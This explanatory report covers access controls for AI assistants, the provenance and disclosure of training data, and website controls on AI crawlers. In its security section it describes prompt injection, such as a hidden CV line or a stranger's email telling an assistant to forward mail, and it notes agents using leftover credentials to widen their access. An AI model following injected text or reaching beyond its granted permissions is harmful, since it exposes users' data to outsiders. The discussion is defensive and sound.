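# Access controls on training data, persistent memory and tool use in deployed AI assistants

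## What an AI assistant can reach and who decides

An AI assistant is a software service that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks in a person's other accounts. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. An assistant's behavior depends partly on training, the process that shaped how its model tends to respond. It also depends on access, which covers the data that went into the model, the information the service keeps about the user, and the outside tools the assistant can operate. Access controls are the rules a system enforces to decide who may read, change or use each of these resources.

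Computer scientists worked out most of the concepts of access control in the 1970s and 1980s, for computers that many people shared. They also apply to AI assistants, but are harder to apply because the program requesting access now chooses many of its own steps.

### The parts of an assistant

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine the text it produces. For each response, the model receives a context containing the user's request, the provider's instructions, earlier messages and anything the surrounding software has fetched. Answering does not change the weights, so information required for later responses must be stored elsewhere, usually in a database of information about the user called a memory store. The software copies entries from this store into later contexts. Tools are outside functions, such as searching a mailbox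 or creating a calendar entry.

To open a mailbox, a model must produce a tool call, a structured text request that names a function and its inputs. Separate software then runs the function or declines to. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* calls the part that plans and sequences these steps the "orchestrator". *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the whole process as a cycle. The system takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context, processes the result, possibly acts, and returns a response. It may fetch context several times within one request. An access check belongs between the model's tool call and the function's execution.

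### A medical letter

Suppose an employee uses an assistant her company pays for, and her mailbox also belongs to the company's account. A hospital has written to her there about a test result. She asks the assistant to find the message and draft a reply requesting a later appointment. At each step, a principal requests access. A principal is a person, organisation, service or agent whose identity the system can check and to which it can give permissions.

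| Step | Resource | Who has a claim to it | Principal asking | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model processes her request | Model weights | The provider; authors of the training texts | The employee, through the company's account | The provider; the employer, by giving her no account |
| The software looks up earlier notes about her | Memory store | The employee, as subject; the provider, as keeper | The assistant's software | The provider; the employee, if she can switch memory off |
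| The assistant finds and opens the letter | Mailbox | The employee, the hospital as author, the employer as account holder | The assistant, acting for the employee | The employee, the employer, the mail service |
| The letter's text enters the context | A copy on the provider's servers | The same three, plus the provider as keeper | The provider's service | The employee or employer, by withholding the letter |
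| The assistant saves a draft | Drafts folder | The employee and the employer | The assistant, acting for the employee | The employee, the employer, the mail service |
| The reply goes out | Sending function | The employee, in whose name it goes, and the employer | The assistant, acting for the employee | The employee, if the software requires her approval; the employer; the mail service |

Someone who wrote a training text has a claim in the first row but cannot refuse access in any row. A guide for patients that a doctor published online may have helped the model learn to explain a test result. The doctor may object to that use or want payment for it, but her chance to refuse came when the provider collected the guide, long before the employee typed anything.

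Claims conflict most directly over the mailbox. The employee may want to keep her employer from reading the letter, while the employer may want a log of everything assistants do in company mailboxes, or may want no assistant in them at all. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper, treat a release as unauthorised when it is "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information". That wording assumes that one person controls the information, but their own warehouse example is less clear-cut. Stock reports are company information, yet they also show how well the warehouse manager works, so the manager has a privacy interest in who reads them.

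Commercial products mostly let the employer decide first. Anthropic says that on Claude's business plans, an owner must enable connectors (links to outside accounts) before any member can use one. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can offer, install or disable plugins for different roles. The employee decides next, and the hospital has no say. Anthropic also says that Claude mirrors the user's existing permissions. This stops the assistant from opening a colleague's mail, but it doesn't restrict access to anything the employee can see herself, including every other medical letter she has received.

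### How a system checks the request

When the employee links her mailbox, she first signs in. This is authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request. She then agrees to a list of permissions. This is authorisation, which grants a principal access to something. The mail service issues an access token, a digital credential that the assistant's software presents with later requests. Each token has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for this kind of authorisation. Booth and colleagues note that OAuth is also the primary method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

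Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. The employee's task needs access to only one letter and one draft. Google's published Gmail scopes are broader. The scope for reading, *gmail.readonly*, covers her messages and settings generally, and *gmail.compose* covers both managing drafts and sending mail. No scope on the list permits drafts alone. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they can, but even the narrowest suitable choice here lets the assistant send mail in her name.

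The token doesn't distinguish drafting an email from sending it, so another control must. By default, Claude needs the user's approval to send, reply to or forward an email, except in an automatic mode. On business plans, the owners decide whether members may skip that step. This control is in Anthropic's software and the employer's settings, and the mail service would accept the message with or without the user's approval.

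The permissions a task needs are also hard to know in advance. Booth and colleagues leave open the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, finds part of the answer in how the agent chooses its plan. The assistant could search for the hospital's name and open one message, or it could read a year of correspondence for background, and both plans might yield a good draft. A token that grants exactly the permissions the second plan requires would satisfy least privilege for that plan but still expose far more than the task required. Zhou and Zhang propose that the planner look, among plans of adequate quality, for a plan π such that A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set available under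 the user's current grant.

Complete mediation means checking every access at the point of use. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. If the employer disables the mail connection at noon, a search at 12:01 should fail, even though the same search worked that morning.

Passing one access check also does not authorize the next step. Permission to read the letter does not include permission to send it to an outside translation service, which would be a new disclosure. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user approves sending a summary to Alice, and the system converts that approval into a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob, because the conversion dropped the recipient's name.

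### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can also use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in the directory where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost the billing information.

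Hardy traced the problem to authority from two sources. The compiler acted partly on the user's permissions and partly on its own, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, objects that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

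An assistant with access to the employee's mailbox is in much the same position as the compiler, because it holds her authority and reads text from anybody who has her address. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. In the employee's case, the search might turn up the hospital's letter along with a stranger's email that tells the assistant to forward other correspondence. If the assistant did so, the stranger would receive mail from an account they cannot open themselves.

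Databases once had a similar weakness, in that attackers could type commands into web forms and the database would run them. Parameterised queries fixed this by making the database engine always treat the input as data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model receives instructions and data as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects that developers may never fully eliminate the problem. Capabilities help less here than they did at Tymshare, where the compiler's code fixed which file each write should use. A model chooses its actions based on everything in its context, so it can misuse any permission it holds.

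The remaining option is to give the assistant fewer permissions. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from saving a draft once it had read the hospital's letter, since the hospital has no rights in the employee's mailbox. A practical compromise would be for the assistant to show the draft in the chat and let the employee save and send it herself.

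Zhou and Zhang make a finer distinction, between information that may inform a decision and a source that may authorise one. The assistant can take the appointment date from the hospital's letter, but a request in the letter cannot authorise it to add a recipient to the reply, however the request is worded.

### Training a model to refuse, and withholding access

A provider can make unwanted actions less likely by training its model to ignore instructions that appear inside documents, or to decline to forward medical correspondence. Suppose, for illustration, that a trained model has a 1% chance of following a hostile instruction on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and above 99% after 500. A real attacker can also learn from each failure and change the wording.

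Withholding access blocks an action regardless of what text the model produces. For example, if the assistant's token doesn't include permission to send email, the mail service rejects every attempt to send it.

This holds only if the check covers every route to the same effect. Withholding sending rights from a token achieves little if the assistant also controls a browser where the employee is signed in to her email. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later article on the identity of AI agents, warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find leftover credentials and use them to gain further access. According to Zhou and Zhang, every effect that the credentials and checks allow must fall within the policy the user approved.

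Training still matters for actions that permissions allow. The employee authorised a draft, and no permission check on the drafts folder will catch a wrong date, or a diagnosis that the appointments desk had no need to see. For consequential actions, though, the case for a limit outside the model seems strong. David C advises designers to assume that an attack could have the same impact as giving the attacker direct access to the tools, and to rely on safeguards that do not depend on the model. NIST likewise judges that "model-only" guardrails are not yet fully equipped for the security problems of agents. Approval prompts fall between training and outside limits, since software enforces the pause but a person decides the outcome. NIST cautions that people who see frequent prompts learn to click "allow" without reading.

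### Taking access back

If the employee later changes her mind, the token is the easiest thing to withdraw. According to OpenAI, disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT also stops related mailbox monitoring. Saltzer and Schroeder considered what happens when an owner revokes access while somebody is using a file. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off may cause severe disruption. Zhou and Zhang observe that revoking an agent's access blocks future reads but does not by itself cancel a request already submitted, and that information cannot be recalled once it has reached a recipient.

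Deleting the copy of the letter on the provider's servers is a separate step. When Claude retrieves data through a connector, Anthropic stores it with the associated chat, and the user can delete it by deleting the chat. The provider can find and erase a stored record because it has a location. A note in the memory store that repeats something from the letter is another record and may need to be deleted separately.

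The doctor's guide has no such location in the model. Training adjusts the weights by small amounts over a vast number of examples, so the guide's influence is spread across many weights that other texts also shaped. Revoking an access token does not remove that influence, because the model does not retrieve the guide when it answers. The provider can delete the guide from its collection, which keeps it out of the next model but does not change the current one. To be sure of removing the guide's influence, the provider would have to train the model again without it, which is expensive. Researchers hope to avoid that expense through unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the guide.

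## Recording and disclosing where training data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from, under what terms, and what people did to it afterwards. A doctor who wrote an online guide can find out whether it was used to train a model only if a record connects her web page to the training set. Much of this information is lost before training begins, as developers copy, clean and combine the text.

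### From the web page to the training set

A crawler first downloads the guide. Crawlers are programs that download web pages in bulk, and site owners can ask them to stay away. The record of the guide's source is best at this stage, since the crawler can store the page's address and the date along with the text. Filtering software then keeps the running text and removes menus and footers, where sites often put their copyright notices. Deduplication removes repeated passages. If somebody has pasted the whole guide into a patient forum, the copy that is kept may be the forum's, in which case its address will point to the wrong owner.

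Researchers and companies then package the text with other material and publish it as a dataset, under a licence they choose. Others combine these datasets into collections. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several rounds of this repackaging and relicensing, after which the original sources are often lost. The text may also go into a fine-tuning set, a smaller body of examples used to shape how a model answers. For example, someone might have a model turn the guide into a hundred questions and answers. These would still contain the doctor's advice, but a search for her sentences might find nothing.

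Mahari and colleagues recorded each dataset's licences, text sources, creators, date and links to the places that host it. These fields help a developer choose between datasets. Tracing a single work takes more detail, as the guide's route suggests:

| Field | Entry for the doctor's guide | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original address and date of collection | The clinic's page, on the day of the crawl | Deduplication keeps a copy from another site |
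| Author and rights holder | The doctor, or the clinic that employs her | Filtering removes the byline and footer |
| Licence, its text and who granted it | The terms on the clinic's page | A compiler puts a new licence on the whole dataset |
| Parent datasets | Every collection the text passed through | A developer cites only the latest one |
| Processing | Filtering, translation, rewriting by a model | Nobody logs the steps |
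| Fingerprint | A code computed from the wording, for finding copies | Rewriting changes the wording |
| Models trained on it | The name and version of each | The developer keeps this private |

The licence field needs particular care because a dataset can carry a clear licence from someone who had no right to license the text in it. Mahari and colleagues point out that dataset creators often compile text that other people wrote, and that most developers seem to assume the creators own it.

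### Audits of dataset licences

Mahari and colleagues audited the 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections. For each dataset, they gathered every licence reported on GitHub, Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and datasets), Papers with Code and elsewhere. Annotators then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not just the accompanying code, and classified that licence by the uses it allowed.

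The audit found that GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Annotators searched for the missing licences and reduced that share to about 30%, so in many cases the creators had chosen a licence that the sites did not show. The sites also labelled datasets too permissively in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases, respectively. Contributors often seemed to have mistaken a licence on the code for a licence on the data.

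The "too permissive" figures include restricted datasets for which a site showed no licence at all. This error is less dangerous than a wrong label, because a company checking the site would at least know that something was missing. Of 432 datasets that the auditors classed as limited to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face gave no licence for 217 and labelled another 122 as open to commercial use. Some of the restrictions are open to dispute. For example, the auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competitors, as a non-commercial licence, although those terms may not bind people who obtained the output from someone else.

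Later audits cover far more material but measure different things. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% named their training datasets in the metadata, the descriptive fields attached to each model. In a smaller sample, 96.5% of 3,338 datasets and 93.4% of 6,664 models had no licence file. Many may still carry a licence label, but *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that uploaders report those labels themselves.

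Restrictions also disappear further along the chain. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that in 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence had imposed. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) inferred missing metadata and then examined the sequences of licences from one model to the next. It found incompatible steps in 154 of 419 distinct sequences, or 36.8%. The share of models affected could be much lower, because permissive licences dominate the most common sequences.

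Licensing shows some signs of improvement. Mahari and colleagues found that 12% of the datasets released in 2023 had no licence, compared with roughly 50–80% before 2022. The 2026 figures on links between models and their data are hard to read as progress, because an auditor can follow only the small minority of chains that developers declare. These audits cover openly shared models and datasets, so for a commercial assistant whose provider keeps its training data private, outsiders depend largely on what the law makes the provider disclose.

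### The European Union's training-content summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most assistants, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents its template as a "common minimal baseline". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a six-page form in three parts:

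- general information about the provider, the model and the types of training data;
- the data sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, crawled and scraped material, user data, synthetic data (data generated by models) and other sources;
- data processing, including how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

Providers use the form to describe their sources and don't have to list individual works. The Act's recital says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the Commission also weighed providers' interest in confidentiality. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began.

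In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller or more open projects: Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, SpeakLeash's Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. Because the search took place before enforcement began, it is better evidence of providers' willingness to publish early than of their compliance since August.

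Microsoft was the only large developer with something similar, a file called a data summary card in the repository for its Phi-4 model. The file's structure closely matched the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act. Blankvoort and colleagues scored it anyway, because a rights holder who found it would probably take it for one. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data in training by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the questions on the sources and uses of personal data. The file scored 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness, compared with 92.9% and 97.1% for Apertus.

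The scores come from 242 weighted checks, which one person applied and another verified. They measure how well a provider filled in the template, and the assessors could not compare the answers with the training data. A provider can also earn a high grade with a short answer. Bria reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little disclosure, and earned an A for usefulness.

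### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013, enacted in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers of any generative AI system made available since January 2022 to post a high-level summary of the system's training datasets, covering 12 categories of information. One category is whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.

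xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. As Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that training datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out two further arguments, that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and that it is unconstitutionally vague.

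On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case proceeds. He criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which falls short of the likelihood an injunction requires.

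xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Much depends on how strictly the judges test the law against the First Amendment. The lower court used intermediate scrutiny, under which a state can justify requiring factual disclosures from businesses fairly readily. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, and Transformer warns that a win on that basis could put nearly any disclosure law at risk. California replies that the summaries are ordinary commercial speech that helps consumers choose between products, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

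A ruling by the same court on 9 November 2026 suggests how it might decide. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the judges let California require companies to disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy, but blocked a requirement to disclose emissions elsewhere in the supply chain because it concerns the conduct of independent third parties. A developer's account of the data it chose for training seems closer to the first kind of disclosure, although other people wrote most of the text. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position at the hearing on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

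### Looking for one work

From a good summary, the doctor could learn that a provider crawled the public web during certain months. Her guide was online then, so the provider may have collected it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about an illustrator looking for one drawing. AB 2013 may give the illustrator a dataset and a collection period to check, but it does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

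She would learn more if the summary named a public dataset that she could download and search. Finding the guide there would show that the developer had obtained a copy, but not that the copy passed the developer's own filtering and was used in training. A failed search would also prove little, because repackaging and rewriting can make a text hard to find. A user of an assistant faces a similar limit, because the EU template covers the use of user data in general, not any one person's conversations.

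This is difficult partly because the rights holder's interest conflicts with the trade-secret claim. A summary vague enough to protect a developer's choice of data will usually be too vague to identify one guide, while a list of every work would come much closer to revealing what xAI says it needs to keep secret.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), an analysis of a proposed further law, concludes that under AB 2013 a copyright holder must sue to establish that a specific work was used. In a lawsuit, similarity between an artist's picture and a model's output is not enough. The artist must also show direct evidence of copying or that the developer had access to the picture. An artist whose work never circulated widely may be unable to show access without seeing the training data.

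### The proposed AB 412

Assembly Bill 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have let rights holders ask whether a developer's training data included their works. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), dated 30 June, an owner would prove their identity and supply the work's US Copyright Office registration number. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training datasets and other relevant records and send back a list of any of the owner's works it found. The search would have to catch cropped, resized and excerpted copies. A developer that failed to answer, and did not correct this within 30 days of a warning, could owe the greater of $1,000 per violation or the owner's actual damages. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation.

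Bauer-Kahan argued that copyright owners cannot exercise their rights without knowing how developers have used their work. The Concept Art Association, a sponsor of the bill, added that developers would also benefit, because they could reassure owners whose work they had not used and negotiate licences with those whose work they had. The bill would not have banned training on copyrighted works or required payment for it. The courts still have to decide whether training without permission is lawful.

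The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, called the bill's demands impossible. In a letter of 1 June, EFF (2026) argued that the Copyright Office offers no consistent way to identify works and match them with owners, and that mass automated searching is not possible. An owner may register a work after the developer has searched. Photographs and newspaper articles may be registered in groups, with little information about each item. A single website can hold millions of posts with no reliable ownership details.

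That letter addressed the version of 28 May, which EFF read as requiring developers to compile and maintain a list of copyrighted works themselves. The June text moved much of that burden to copyright owners by having them provide a registration number, so a developer would no longer need to work out who owned every post on a forum. Matching could still be difficult, since a number from a group registration may not identify one photograph. EFF's Joe Mullin also noted on Techdirt that software companies can register proprietary code without revealing it to the public. The bill let developers request other information reasonably necessary for the search, but they could not insist on a copy in a form suitable for training, so how well the search worked would have depended on what else owners could supply.

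EFF also doubted the need for the bill. It argued that uncertainty about training data had not kept copyright owners out of court, citing more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the US. These suits show that some owners can sue, but the Judiciary Committee was concerned about owners who gave up because of the cost, and the number of suits doesn't measure how many did. EFF further objected that federal copyright law overrides the bill. The committee thought an express conflict unlikely but left open whether courts might find an implied one.

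The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, but it then stalled until the following year. Two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 412*, it was "held under submission" on 13 August, meaning that the committee then considering it did not send it on for a vote. The legislative session ended on 31 August, so its supporters would have to introduce a new bill. Even if AB 412 had passed, it would have helped the doctor only if she had registered her guide, because it covered only works on file with the Copyright Office and certain old sound recordings.

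## How website owners refuse or charge AI crawlers

The clinic that published the doctor's guide had its best chance of keeping the guide out of training data when a crawler first visited its website. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, set up a server to block them, or charge their operators for pages. An operator can ignore the request, but getting past a server's block takes some effort.

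### A crawler's visit

A crawler identifies itself with a user agent, a short label such as *GPTBot* that it sends with each request. It should then read robots.txt, a public text file in which the owner lists the pages that each crawler may visit. If the clinic wanted to appear in ChatGPT's search results but stay out of OpenAI's training data, its file could read:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
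Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site, but the owner could name a single folder instead. The Rio Times' *How Publishers Can Protect Content From AI* explains that a crawler with no group of its own follows the site's general rules. This file has no general rules, so every other crawler may visit.

When a crawler requests a page, the server can send it, refuse, or reply with a price. RFC 9309, the standard for robots.txt, states that the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation. A crawler that never reads the file can still request every page.

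To enforce a refusal, the owner must set the server, or a security service in front of it, to reject certain user agents or network addresses. This check is weak because any program can identify itself as *GPTBot* or as an ordinary browser. Web Bot Auth, described in HostScore's *Cloudflare Launches ‘Pay Per Crawl’ to Let Publishers Monetize AI Access*, is stronger because the crawler's operator signs each request with a cryptographic key and the server checks the signature. This helps with crawlers whose operators want them to be recognised, but the operator of a scraper posing as a human visitor has no reason to sign requests.

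### Training, search and live requests

AI companies crawl the web to collect training text, to index pages for later searches, and to fetch pages when a user asks a question. Several companies use a different crawler for each purpose:

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | meta-externalagent, which also indexes content |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | meta-webindexer |
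| A user's live request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | meta-externalfetcher |

OpenAI lets website owners refuse GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot independently. It says ChatGPT-User might not follow robots.txt, because a user started the visit, and Meta says meta-externalfetcher may bypass the file too. If a patient asks ChatGPT about the doctor's guide, the assistant might therefore fetch it despite the clinic's rules. The text would then enter the context of that conversation, not the training data.

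Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a crawler that gathers pages for both search and training, so an owner who blocks it may lose their place in search results. Google's alternative is Google-Extended, a name that owners can list in robots.txt although no separate crawler uses it. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), disallowing it keeps pages from being used to train Gemini or for grounding (supplying pages to the model as it answers) in Gemini Apps and the developer platform Vertex AI. It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated answers in Google Search. Those have a separate opt-out in Search Console, Google's service for website owners.

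All these rules apply to a website rather than a text, so if someone pastes the guide into a patient forum, the forum's owner decides which crawlers may read that copy. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) points out that an AI company can also get text from another firm that scraped it. A new refusal does not affect copies a company has already collected.

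### Blocking and charging through Cloudflare

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare, which can reject a request before it reaches the site's server. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) describes separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents acting for a user in real time. All customers, including those on the free plan, can use them.

Crawlers that collect data for both search and training make it harder to block training alone. In July 2026, Cloudflare said that from 15 September it would block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's combined crawlers on any site whose owner had chosen to block training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the middle option that Cloudflare then added. This option, "Disallow AI Training", blocks crawlers that only collect training data, but it admits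 the three combined crawlers and publishes a no-training preference in robots.txt. The stricter "Block" setting also blocks the combined crawlers. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training.

The middle option would keep the clinic in Google's search results. But Google's crawler would still fetch the guide, and the clinic would have to trust Google not to train on it. Microsoft does not expect to read the new rule until early 2027.

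In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, a system that lets website owners charge crawlers. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), the owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay. A crawler that requests a page without offering payment receives the price and the code HTTP 402, "Payment Required". If it accepts the price, the server sends the page. TechRepublic's *Content Creators, Want to Charge or Block AI Crawlers?* notes that a crawler operator with no billing arrangement is effectively blocked until it sets one up.

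Pay per crawl appeals to small sites because they don't have to negotiate a contract with each AI company. But it was still in private beta in July 2026, when Cloudflare announced a different payment scheme, Pay Per Use. Campbell (2026) reports in *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* that sites in this scheme earn money when their content appears in AI answers, and that Cloudflare named only two partners. Such payments are harder to apply to training than to pages an assistant retrieves, because training leaves no retrieval to count.

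### Shared preferences and licences

An owner who relies on robots.txt must track the crawler names of every AI company. The AIPREF working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is trying to agree on a common vocabulary for owners to express their preferences. Its charter excludes technical enforcement.

The group has been slow to agree. One round of final comments on its drafts ended without consensus, and the chairs then proposed cutting the contentious terms. The August 2026 draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that it did not represent a consensus. The group has set aside a companion draft on attaching preferences to web content while it works on the vocabulary.

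On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a simpler signal, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted to the IETF that day. A website owner adds a group named `__usage_ai-training` to robots.txt and lists the pages that companies may or may not use for training. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that the proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and that it expires on 3 May 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

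Under the draft, neither silence nor a rule addressed to all crawlers counts as a refusal, which could leave many sites without a stated preference. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample contained only general rules. Media News' *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI* (2026) adds that companies may give their own tokens priority over the shared token, and that private licences can override the shared token.

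The companies also plan to interpret the signal differently. Google will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site says otherwise, so a site that only wants to avoid training could also disappear from Gemini's grounded answers. Microsoft treats training and grounded answers as separate choices. Microsoft plans to start applying the signal on 1 February 2027, Google at some point in 2027, and OpenAI within months of the announcement. Anthropic has begun work on it. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that Meta praised the idea without committing to it.

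Besides allowing or refusing crawlers, website owners can use Really Simple Licensing (RSL) to publish licence terms that software can read, though these terms do not stop a crawler whose operator ignores them. RSL's steering committee released version 1.0 in December 2025 and considers it stable enough to use. Reddit, Quora and Yahoo backed the project at its launch three months earlier, but TechCrunch's *RSS co-creator launches new protocol for AI data licensing* (2025) questioned whether their support would get the major AI labs to negotiate.

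### The spread of restrictions

*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by the Data Provenance Initiative, documented the first wave of refusals. As *terms.txt* (2026) recounts, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the training datasets studied, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

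News publishers have restricted access more heavily. In February 2024, Press Gazette found that 61 of the 106 biggest news sites in the UK and US blocked at least one AI crawler. Tobitt reports that by January 2026, 79% of almost 100 top sites blocked at least one training crawler, and 71% blocked at least one crawler used for live searches or retrieval.

Publishers seem more willing to admit search crawlers than training crawlers. ECO's *Proibido treinar, permitido citar. A estratégia de 70 publishers face à IA* (2026) reports that, of 70 large publishers studied by the consultancy FT Strategies, 39 blocked GPTBot but only 16 blocked OAI-SearchBot. Thirty-three blocked Google-Extended, and none fully blocked Googlebot. The January survey found that a much higher share, 49%, blocked OAI-SearchBot, but it covered different publishers, so the gap does not show that attitudes softened during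 the year.

### Do crawlers comply?

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* cites earlier research in which well-known training crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, obeyed robots.txt when tested.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared how bots responded to increasingly strict rules, from a request to crawl more slowly to a complete ban. Under a complete ban, a compliant bot should fetch only robots.txt itself, so the researchers scored each bot by the share of its requests that were for that file, with 1 meaning full compliance. Bots generally complied less as the rules became stricter. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied more than most, though slightly less than crawlers that companies use for search-engine optimisation. Some bots appeared fewer than ten times, so their individual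 scores are unreliable.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers monitor and charge AI bots, found less compliance. It estimated that 30% of AI bots' page fetches in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed explicit robots.txt rules, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. For ChatGPT-User, 42% of fetches reached sites that had explicitly blocked it. That figure is less surprising because OpenAI says these visits may not follow robots.txt.

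These findings may differ partly because they cover different kinds of bot. TollBit counts live retrieval as well as training. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by about 15% while live retrieval rose by about 33%. Spoofing, in which a program uses another crawler's name, also makes the figures less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research that traced some apparent violations to spoofing.

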